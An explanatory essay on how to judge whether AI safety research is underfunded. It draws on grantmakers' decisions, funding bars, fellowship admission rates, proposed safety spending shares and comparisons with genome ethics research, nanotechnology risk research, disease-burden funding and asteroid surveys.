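A list of open problems can show that work remains, but not how much of it another million dollars would get done. Grantmakers have to estimate this whenever they accept or reject a proposal. Their decisions, and those of people who run fellowships or hire researchers, are the most direct evidence of marginal value in AI safety. But nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations judging their own work.

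### A team that tripled in size

Coefficient Giving's recent growth was close to a natural experiment. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a member of the funder's technical AI safety team, reported that the team had tripled its staff in a year but still had only three people investigating grants. The team gave $40 million in 2024 and expected to give over $140 million in 2025. The final totals were a little higher but grew at almost the same rate. Mendel wrote that the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", meaning that the team had funded about three times as much of both the best work and the borderline work.

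Mendel's judgement conflicts with logarithmic returns, whether annual giving or cumulative spending is what matters. If it is annual giving, a 3.5-fold increase should cut the value of the last dollar to 29% of its old level, and each dollar of the extra $100 million would on average do half as much good as the last dollar of 2024. The predicted fall is smaller for cumulative spending, at about half, because the field's recorded philanthropic funding to date only about doubled in 2025.

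That judgement is hard to check. Mendel was recruiting for his own team, and most of the 2025 grants were only months old, so staff could compare only expected results. A change in the typical grant is also easier to notice than a change in the marginal one. Suppose that in 2024 a dollar did 2 units of good on average and 1 unit at the margin. If half the 2025 money did 3.5 units per dollar and the other half did 0.5, the average would still be 2, but the marginal dollar would do half as much good as in 2024. Mendel's claim covers marginal grants too, but he gives no figures for them.

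The opportunities also changed between the two years. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), AI progress had given safety researchers useful new tools and had greatly increased the number of qualified people who wanted to work on safety. Because the team had started slowly, good projects were probably already waiting for money in 2024, and it could expand for a while without lowering its standards.

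A more basic problem is that staff and money grew together. Suppose impact is proportional to the square root of the money multiplied by the square root of the grantmakers' time. Tripling both would triple the impact, so impact per dollar would stay the same, as Mendel reported. But tripling the money alone would raise impact by only 73%, and impact per dollar would fall by 42%. The team's growth is therefore much stronger evidence for adding grantmakers and money together than for adding money alone.

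Grantmakers can also create new opportunities, although the usual returns curves are based on a fixed set. Mendel describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and founded Theorem, a start-up that develops ways to prove mathematically that software is correct. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

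One of Mendel's colleagues gave a more general account in a comment on the post. Mendel knew more than the colleague about interpretability and theory, so he could write better calls for proposals, review applications faster and defend unusual grants. The colleague thought the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in both areas without him. This would explain how a larger team could give more without lowering its standards, but both accounts come from people who were trying to hire.

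### Why good groups still lack money

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving described a shortage of grantmakers across the whole field. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that hiring one person fewer usually left that money unspent for another year. The funder had closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than reviewing applications or renewing grants.

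The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to reconcile with the five organisations he named that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million, including the evaluation group METR and the research fellowship MATS. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to investigate projects for a month or two and then gives away millions. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't.

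Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, mostly within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money.

| Why a good group may still lack money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants less of its budget to come from Coefficient Giving | Other donors |
| Its extra work would be useful but falls below the funding bar | Opportunities good enough to clear the bar |
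| It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't review every grantee every few months | Grantmakers' time |
| It is waiting for a review | Grantmakers' time |

Hiring more grantmakers would shorten the queue for reviews, but it wouldn't directly help a group that needs a different donor, and it would help a project below the bar only if a grantmaker could improve the plan. Alexander and Muehlhauser could therefore both be right, depending on how many unfunded projects fall into each row. Coefficient Giving has not published those numbers, although one reader suggested sharing the reasons projects went unfunded with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Yearly totals for each row would indicate saturation well. A growing share of projects below an unchanged bar would suggest that good opportunities were running out, while a longer queue would show only that the funder needed more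 staff.

Marcus Abramovitch, who has made AI safety grants, doubted the shortage for another reason. He divided an estimated 1,400 people in the field by about 50 full-time grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations each. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the calculation should count everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding. Abramovitch answered that a surplus of money might instead mean that some grantmakers should do the research themselves.

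Their disagreement is about absorptive capacity, which is how much new money or how many new people a field can use well in a given time. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants. In that case, reviewing proposals faster would achieve little, and the value of an extra grantmaker would depend on whether grantmakers can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Scher had seen no evidence that justified confidence that they can. Theorem is an encouraging example, but a fair test would also include projects that grantmakers encouraged but that failed.

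Some other funders also think the main shortage lies elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety and related work, announced in 2026 that it was closing. The fund's departing head, writing in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck. He put more weight on the community's ability to notice important, overlooked ideas. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spend so little time on technical work or building organisations. EA Funds, which is launching a successor fund, argues that the field has too few organisations to absorb the money it expects. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000, because a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone can try an idea at all.

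Coefficient Giving's hiring suggests that it sees little value in spending money without good judgement. It extended the deadline for its 2026 round because it had too few applications, but then received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email posted by one applicant. Muehlhauser said that rounds often end with unfilled posts because too few candidates meet the standard and managers have little time. The funder therefore seems to think that a slightly weaker grantmaker, with tens of millions of dollars to direct, would not be worth hiring. Several commenters suspected that it just liked being selective.

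Funders can also give money faster if each decision takes less work. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Comparing how quick and slow decisions turn out would show whether the slow reviews were worth the time or whether procedure caused some of the shortage.

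### The margin depends on who is giving

Because funders face different restrictions, the next dollar can be worth more from one donor than from another. Coefficient Giving estimated that outside donors' opportunities are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last AI safety dollar, partly because Good Ventures won't fund some groups and others need local donors. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having European funders. Coefficient Giving added that many organisations don't want most of their money to come from one place, and that new donors may notice projects it has missed.

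The funder also argued that the whole field was underfunded, since climate philanthropy received about 20 times as much. Underfunding would raise the value of a dollar from Good Ventures and from other donors equally, so it can't explain a difference in value between them.

Part of the gap may arise because one donation can allow a group to accept another. If a group lets Good Ventures pay for no more than half of its budget, each outside dollar allows it to accept another from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the last Good Ventures grant and 1.5 units at the group. An outside dollar then brings the group $2, which do 3 units of good, but the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have done 1 unit elsewhere. The donor therefore adds 2 units, which makes the opportunity look twice as good as the last Good Ventures grant, although the group's work does only 1.5 times as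 much good per dollar.

Coefficient Giving made the estimate while recruiting donors, but other evidence gives it some support. In a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that ended around the beginning of 2025, funders gave more than $19 million after planning to give $5–15 million. One grant recommender in that round estimated that the funding bar was 1.5 to 3 times as high for groups Good Ventures avoided as for other groups.

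This advantage may already have shrunk. Among nine funders, Coefficient Giving's grants should rise 2.5-fold in 2026, while the other funders' combined giving should rise about 5.5-fold. If returns are logarithmic on both sides and the new donors fill the gaps, an advantage of two to five times would fall to between 0.9 and 2.3 times. At the lower end, an outside donor would do no better than Good Ventures. The advantage would last longer if the new donors avoided the same groups as Good Ventures.

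Knowledge can also give a small donor an advantage. Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to distribute as they see fit, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few promising researchers whom others have overlooked. Manifund's best example is $143,000 of early funding for the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

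Manifund calculates that if its grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme has given away in total. But this measures how much later funders valued Timaeus, not how much its research reduced any risk. Manifund also picked the example after Timaeus had succeeded, and nobody knows what the group would have done without the money.

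### Funding bars and borderline grants

A funder with more good applications than money has to raise its bar for approval, so a record of the bar over time can show whether money is becoming scarcer. The Long-Term Future Fund kept one of the few public records. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average score was above the bar. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives the bar as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

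The first increase came in the month FTX collapsed. Over the following year, the fund received more and better applications but unusually few donations. By August 2023, it was rejecting projects it would have accepted a year earlier. The value of an extra dollar had therefore probably risen, even though the field had gained people.

The fund also showed what it could buy with different budgets. It ranked its recent applications by score, added up their costs and wrote fictional examples based on the real projects at each budget level.

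| Budget for six months | Example of a grant the fund could add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to study new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate to develop a new interpretability method |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
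| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a graduate whose earlier grant had produced little to try agent foundations |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't find particularly important |

The examples get weaker as the budget grows, which shows diminishing returns. But the scores don't show how quickly value falls, because a project that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2. Managers also carefully scored only the applications near the bar. To draw a returns curve, they would have had to estimate how many dollars they would give up elsewhere to fund each project.

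A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund suggests that borderline applicants had become stronger. In 2023, a typical borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university with some evidence of ability but an unconvincing project. The November 2024 list described fictional borderline grants of $6,000 to $175,000, and several of the applicants had published research or advised governments. One grant would give three people $65,000 to build a test of how far language models pursue goals. However, the fund wrote both lists to attract donors, and an applicant with an impressive CV can still propose a weak project.

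The fund's closure is not evidence that small grants have stopped being useful. Its managers preferred other work, and some of the grants they liked best created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. They also noted that several other funders had started making similar grants since 2017. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund's grants. These could continue the record if they include the funding bar and the number of applications just below it.

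### Fellowship places and unfilled jobs

Fellowship admission rates play the same role for researchers as the funding bar does for grants. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had five fellows in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants. Zurek (2026) found in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many other fellowships admit fewer than 3%.

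A low admission rate could mean that programmes turn away many people who would do good research. The best rejected applicant would then be almost as good as the last one admitted, and paying for more places would add a lot. It could also mean that the field attracts far more beginners than it can use, so that another hopeful researcher adds very little. These explanations point to different shortages, so a donor might do a lot of good by paying for another place with a mentor, even if a student might add little by applying.

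The admission rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it depends on how many people apply and how many programmes each person tries. Someone who applies to five fellowships that each admit 5% has a 23% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. If the same people sent more applications, the published rates would fall.

Unfilled fellowship places are more informative. Zurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite having many applicants. Their organisers apparently think the next applicant isn't worth a mentor's time. But they may be wrong about some of the people they reject, since even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well and reviewers have little time for each application.

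It is also unclear where all the fellows will work. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026, more than the 1,400 to 1,700 that McAleese's count implies for the entire field. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If other programmes did equally well, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and could double the field in a year, but Zurek doubts that they do as well as MATS. Either many fellows will leave the field, or it is much larger than McAleese's count suggests.

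Employers have trouble filling senior posts. Zurek identifies a shortage of people who can manage researchers and of experienced heads of operations. Many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. An extra senior person can add as much as several junior ones, because a research manager who can supervise four people makes it possible to hire them. Training more beginners without finding more managers would add much less.

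This evidence is weaker than the number of posts about hiring suggests. Zurek relied heavily on a few authors, particularly staff at MATS and Coefficient Giving, and found no solid data showing that the field has too few founders. A job can also stay vacant because the pay is low or the employer is too selective. A better test would be to follow people who narrowly missed a place or a job and see what they did instead.

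### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Economists already use this kind of test to study science funding. In a regression discontinuity design, they compare applicants who scored just above a funder's cut-off with those who scored just below it. Comparing all funded applicants with all rejected ones would be misleading, because funders choose the stronger applicants. Those near the cut-off are usually very similar, and one more generous reviewer might have changed who got funded. If the applicants just above it later achieve more, the grant is probably the reason.

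Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. Reviewers scored the applications, and NIH mostly funded the best-scoring ones until the money ran out. Because NIH made some exceptions, Jacob and Lefgren first measured how much crossing the cut-off raised the chance of getting a grant. They then compared that increase with the change in later publications at the cut-off.

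Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Researchers near the funding cut-off would therefore have published around 14 papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected researchers found money elsewhere and carried on. Those other funders then had less to give to other people, whose lost work the study couldn't measure, so the NIH didn't necessarily pay $1.7 million for each additional paper.

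In a companion study, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH fellowship for recent PhD graduates also led to about one extra publication in five years. Because junior researchers publish less, this was an increase of about 20%. Many small AI safety grants go to people at a similar stage, so this study may be the closer comparison.

A similar study of AI safety grants could begin with the Long-Term Future Fund's records. The fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and approved 263. Its scores were most precise near the funding bar, where precision matters most for this method. Researchers could follow all applicants who scored within half a point of the bar and record, three years later, who still worked on AI safety and what they had produced. Experienced reviewers could then rate the work without knowing who had received a grant.

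The changes in the bar allow a second comparison. An application that scored 2.7 would have succeeded in July 2023 but failed in August, so comparing people with the same score before and after the change would help separate the effect of the grant from differences in ability. The November 2022 change would be harder to use, because FTX's collapse also made it harder for rejected applicants to find money elsewhere.

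One weakness is that the fund's managers knew the cutoff when they gave their scores. If they raised their favourites just enough to pass, applicants just above and just below the cutoff would no longer be alike. An unusual number of scores slightly above the cutoff would be a warning sign. A funder could avoid the problem by drawing lots among borderline proposals. If it has 40 that it can't rank with confidence and enough money for 20, it would lose little by choosing at random and would get a fair comparison.

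The study would also need many applicants. Suppose there are 75 people on each side of the bar, and after three years 65% of those with grants still work on AI safety, compared with 50% of the others. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is 8 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be only borderline evidence of an effect. With 300 people on each side, the standard error would fall to 4 points, but several funders would probably have to combine their records.

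Even a large study could miss the grants that matter most. EA Funds expects most early grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. If one borderline grant in 100 is a major success, a group of 75 has a 47% chance of containing none. The method is also of little use for evaluating a $70 million grant to an established laboratory, because there are too few similar applicants to compare it with.

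Funders could collect one part of this evidence much sooner by sending each rejected applicant one email, a year after the decision, asking whether they went ahead with another funder's money. If the proportion who did rose from 20% now to 60% in two years' time, the share of borderline projects that depend on the grant would fall from 80% to 40%, so the next grant would directly enable half as much new work.

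## Yardsticks for how much risk research is enough

Following up rejected applicants takes years, and the results would apply only to small grants. A quicker approach is to compare a field's spending with a standard for how much it ought to spend. The standard might be a share of the industry's research budget, or an amount based on the harm that the research could prevent. Both kinds of standard measure neglect in the second sense, getting less support than a problem deserves.

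### The one-third proposal

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, set the best-known standard for AI. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use.

They gave little reason for choosing a third. They cited the stakes and described the amount as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. But if the rest goes to capabilities, that is twice as much as safety gets. They also cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That may suggest safety needs more work, but it doesn't show that a third of the budget is the right amount.

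Their definition of the work is also broad. Besides interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, it covers robustness, reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so a company could count much of its ordinary work on product reliability towards the total.

### Promises, measurements and bills

No major AI company or government appears to have adopted the one-third share. OpenAI made the most prominent similar promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. Because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, the promised amount would be only about 1% of OpenAI's total after four years if that total doubled every year.

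Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the proposed one-third share, but the estimate covers only one week and leaves out salaries. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported, so the figure doesn't represent its total safety effort.

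Safety's share of a company's computing could be very different from its share of the whole R&D budget. Suppose a company spends 70% of its R&D budget on computing and 30% on staff. If safety gets 6% of the computing and 25% of the staff, it gets about 12% of the whole budget, about twice its share of the computing.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that other developers publish similar figures, and said it would let outside evaluators monitor its own. California state senator Josh Becker proposed making such reports compulsory in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which he introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide computing between risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers, according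 to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill includes minimum spending on safety and security, and the government could change the limits over time.

Most other AI bills regulate what developers do and disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries are converging on requirements to publish safety frameworks. A 2026 draft federal law would add incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of these requirements sets a share of spending. H.R. 6402, introduced in December 2025, would instead ask the National Academy of Sciences to propose a grant programme for safe AI, with a budget and timeline (congress.wiki).

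### A rough ratio of safety to total spending

Our estimate of how far the field is from a third depends heavily on what we count. We can use Anthropic's costs to make a low estimate of total spending. Epoch AI cites a projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and similar items, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. If four leading developers each spent that much, their total would be about $39 billion. The $9.7 billion figure is probably too low for OpenAI and Google, but it also includes the cost of serving customers, which isn't research.

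A high estimate of AI spending counts the money going into AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI puts at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The table uses $400 billion as a round figure. Most of the computing power this buys doesn't belong to the companies that build the most advanced models, so this figure makes safety's share look especially small.

| What counts as safety spending | Amount | Compared with $39 billion | Compared with $400 billion |
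|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | $157 million | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Grants from nine philanthropic funders | $541 million | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Those grants, plus 373 company safety staff at $2 million each | $1.3 billion | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Those grants, plus 6% of the four developers' costs | $2.9 billion | 7.4% | 0.7% |

The grants are from 2025, while the staff count and the 6% are from 2026. The last row also assumes that every developer gives safety the same share as Anthropic does, and that this share applies to all costs.

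The highest ratio in the table is almost 190 times the lowest, so any single figure needs an explanation of what it includes. But even the highest is less than a quarter of the proposed ratio of one third, so by that standard AI safety is still neglected under all of these definitions.

A third of $39 billion is $13 billion a year. The field's philanthropic funding now comes to roughly $1.2 million for each person working in it. At that rate, $13 billion would pay for nearly 11,000 people, six to eight times as many as work in the field now. Some of the money could instead go to larger experiments. But the one-third proposal doesn't include an estimate of how many good projects lack funding, or how many people could supervise them.

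### When a fixed share makes sense

A fixed share can be the right rule if returns are logarithmic. Suppose the benefit from spending S on safety and C on capabilities is

benefit = a ln S + b ln C

where a and b reflect how much each kind of research has to offer. The best division makes the last dollar equally valuable in both, so a/S = b/C, and safety's share of the budget should be a/(a + b). A third is therefore right if safety research has half as much to offer as capabilities research, whether the budget is $1 billion or $100 billion.

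Bengio and colleagues didn't estimate these quantities, and *a* probably rises as AI becomes more dangerous. People also disagree about *b*. Someone who thinks faster capabilities research makes a catastrophe more likely may consider that research's value to society negative, in which case the formula gives no sensible share.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes a share of computing for safety that is meant to depend on the danger. Companies would devote a quarter of their computing to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and more after that. The strongest public model used in the calculation scored 169.

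The quarter comes from nuclear power, where ptd found that safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The threshold seems to come from a comparison with Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion of damage. ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. At that rate, a 36-point rise is about seven doublings, which would turn $5 billion into roughly $700 billion. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

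The nuclear comparison is also weak because a plant's safety spending goes largely to known equipment, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, that regulators require before the plant can run. The percentage results from meeting those requirements. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent list of equipment to buy, so spending the same percentage wouldn't give them the same protection.

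A ratio can also improve without extra safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company slows down by cutting capabilities R&D from 66% of its computing to 20%. If safety research used 5% before and after the cut, its share of the computing used for safety and capabilities research combined would rise from 7% to 20%. The slowdown might reduce risk by giving safety researchers more time, but they would do no more research per month. The source of extra safety computing therefore matters, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models that choice.

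### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

Governments have reserved fixed shares of research budgets before. The Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence human DNA, set aside money from its start in 1990 for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome programme, had announced in 1988 that it would pay for ethics research. NIH eventually set aside about 5% of its genome budget, and the Department of Energy, the other main American funder, about 3%. In 1993 Congress required NIH to set aside at least 5%.

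The percentages seem to have been political commitments rather than estimates of how much research the subject needed, but they protected the money from competition with laboratory science and gave lawyers, philosophers and social scientists a reason to specialise in genetics. On a budget of around $3 billion, 3–5% comes to $90–150 million over the life of the project.

But the programme had little power to turn its findings into policy, and in 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to review the issues. Congress didn't pass the main federal law against genetic discrimination until 2008, five years after the project ended. Raising the share from 5% to 10% might have produced more studies of discrimination without getting that law passed any sooner. AI governance research could have the same problem if governments aren't interested in using it.

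### The risks of nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, shows how much the reported share of risk research can depend on labels. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense asked the government to spend at least $100 million a year on research into the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. That was about a tenth of the initiative's budget, and 10% became a common demand among critics.

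The initiative reported spending $37.7 million on such research in 2006, or about 3% of its $1.3 billion total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 119 projects behind that figure. In a 2008 report, it found that 22 of them, which received about a fifth of the money, weren't mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these explored ways to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. Excluding all 22 lowers the share to about 2.3%.

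A stricter definition gives an even lower figure. Andrew Maynard, of the Woodrow Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, counted only about $11 million of highly relevant risk research in 2005, when the government reported $38.5 million. If the initiative had set a 10% minimum without a clear definition, agencies could have met part of it by relabelling projects they were already paying for.

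Independent reviewers were more concerned about what the money was for. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the government's plan lacked essential elements of a research strategy. In 2012, when spending on risk had grown, another of the council's committees recommended keeping core funding at about $120 million a year for five years, with modest additions to fill particular gaps, such as the need for better instruments and shared data. The $120 million was about 6–7% of the initiative's budget, less than the critics' 10%, though more in dollars than Environmental Defense had asked for. The committee's method is a better model for AI because a funder can check whether each gap has closed and reduce spending when it has.

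### Auditing what counts as safety

Computing power is easier to check than a list of research projects. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen propose that companies record every computing job, including how long it ran, on which chips, for whom and with which model. Companies would then publish how much of their total computing power went to capabilities.

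Dean and Larsen think this basic method is too easy to cheat, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total computing, the error could exceed Anthropic's entire safety share. Such an audit could detect a large cut in capabilities research but might miss a company doubling or abandoning its safety research.

The purpose of a computing job is harder to verify than its size. An auditor can confirm that a training run used 10,000 chip-hours, but would find it harder to confirm whether a run that made a chatbot more obedient was for safety or for sales. If a broad category such as "risk mitigation" includes the filters that check customers' messages, a company's safety figure could also rise while its research stayed the same, because those filters use more computing whenever the company gains customers.

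Auditors can reduce the problem by keeping the definition fixed and tracking changes within one company. If the share of Anthropic's R&D computing used for safety fell from 6% to 3% while its total R&D computing grew by half, it would be using a quarter less computing for safety. That would be a useful warning even though nobody knows the right share.

### Research funding and the burden of disease

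Medical researchers use a yardstick based on harm instead of industry size. They compare the money spent on each disease with its burden, often measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. They then use a regression to estimate how much funding a disease with a given burden usually gets, and a disease that gets much less looks underfunded. This method formalizes the comparison between tuberculosis and cancer research.

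Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) applied the method to NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996. Funding had no clear relationship with the number of people who had a disease, a weak one with deaths (a correlation of 0.40) and a stronger one with DALYs (0.62). Even DALYs explained less than 40% of the variation in funding. Relative to their DALYs, AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received generous funding, while chronic lung disease, peptic ulcers and conditions around birth received little. The list of underfunded diseases changed with the measure of burden.

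Gillum and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2011 using 2006 funding data. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in NIH funding, slightly less than before, although the Institute of Medicine had recommended in 1998 that NIH give more weight to disease burden. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its US burden predicted, and depression about $700 million less. Perinatal conditions had gone from underfunded to overfunded.

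These comparisons are useful for spotting diseases that may have been overlooked, but they use the average disease as the standard. If NIH spent too little on every disease by the same proportion, none would look underfunded. The regression also leaves out whether scientists have promising ideas. And it can make successful research look wasteful. For example, better AIDS drugs reduced deaths, which lowered the disease's burden and made its research budget look more excessive.

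The problem is worse for a catastrophe that has never happened. Its recorded burden is zero, so any research on it looks overfunded, and successful prevention would keep the burden at zero. COVID-19 had no recorded burden in 2018, so a regression on past deaths would have given no reason to study it. Gillum and colleagues also tested projections of future burden. Forecasters can project deaths from diabetes using decades of records, but they have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

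An analyst could use expected deaths instead, but the result then depends almost entirely on a disputed probability. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction each year means 8,000 expected deaths a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance means 8 million, more than five times the annual deaths from lead poisoning. People who disagree about the probability can reach opposite conclusions about whether AI safety is underfunded, even if they agree about everything else.

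### Spending limits based on expected loss

Economists also struggle to calculate a budget from a possible loss. A rule from information security limits spending on protection to about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and explains that the best amount is often far lower, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. The rule depends on assumptions about how quickly spending reduces the chance of a breach, and these may not hold for AI safety research.

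Suppose we apply it anyway to a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 each year, the expected loss is $1 billion and the limit is $370 million. The $1.78 billion that the nine philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026 would be almost five times that limit. If the chance is 1 in 100, the limit is $370 billion, about 200 times what those funders expect to give.

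*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much larger figure by estimating what society should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely. In its model, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even with the very low risk estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. World consumption is roughly $80 trillion a year, so 10% would be about $8 trillion. The amount is so large partly because the baseline model assumes that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, so people would have an enormously rich future to lose.

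The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", which may be right but doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone. The planner in the model pays for certainty, which no research programme can provide. If researchers had only $5 billion of useful projects ready this year, a planner willing to pay $8 trillion should fund those projects and pay to develop more, but spending the rest on research this year would achieve almost nothing.

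## Fields where completion could be measured: asteroid surveys and clinical trials

No one can tell from a spending target when the work is finished. Astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids have kept an up-to-date estimate of how close their search is to complete for more than 25 years. Medical researchers can also work out, at least in hindsight, which trial settled a question about a treatment. Both fields reached a point where more work of the same kind added very little, which the astronomers noticed but most of the medical researchers did not.

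### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit comes close to Earth's. One more than 1 km wide could cause a global disaster, although such an impact happens only about once every 700,000 years. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids of this size, with the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years. *A Strategy for Finding Near Earth Objects with the SDSS Telescope* traces that goal to a 1995 report. When the search was ordered, astronomers knew of about 200 of these asteroids, some 20% of the total, according to *Astronomy* magazine (2025).

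To know when it has found 90%, NASA has to estimate the total, including the asteroids nobody has seen. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes a method that also works for counting wildlife. Suppose an ecologist marks 100 fish and puts them back in a lake. If half the fish in a later catch are marked, then probably about half the fish in the lake are too, so the lake holds about 200. For asteroids, being listed in the catalogue of known asteroids is the equivalent of being marked. When a new survey searches the sky without consulting the catalogue, the share of its detections that are already listed is an estimate of how complete the catalogue is.

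*NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (Mainzer, Grav and colleagues, 2011) used an infrared space telescope to estimate how complete the catalogue of large near-Earth asteroids was. The telescope detected 175 asteroids more than 1 km wide, 16 of them new. The other 159 were already in the catalogue, which suggests that it was 91% complete. Since the catalogue listed about 911 asteroids of that size, the total would be about 1,000.

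With so few new objects, the 91% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so it is too close to 90% to show whether the catalogue had passed that mark. Mainzer and colleagues also simulated which asteroids their telescope was likely to miss. After correcting for these, they estimated a total of 981, making the catalogue 93% complete. NASA had therefore reached its goal by 2011, at most three years late.

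Astronomers expected the delay five years before the deadline because they could measure how much of the search was left. By January 2001, they knew of 467 asteroids of roughly this size, about half the total. Morrison, Harris and Yeomans (2001) warned in *NEO News Survey status 20 Jan 2001* that this was more than halfway to the goal in numbers but not in time and effort. A simulation published in 2003 showed that LINEAR, the most productive survey, could not reach the goal by 2008.

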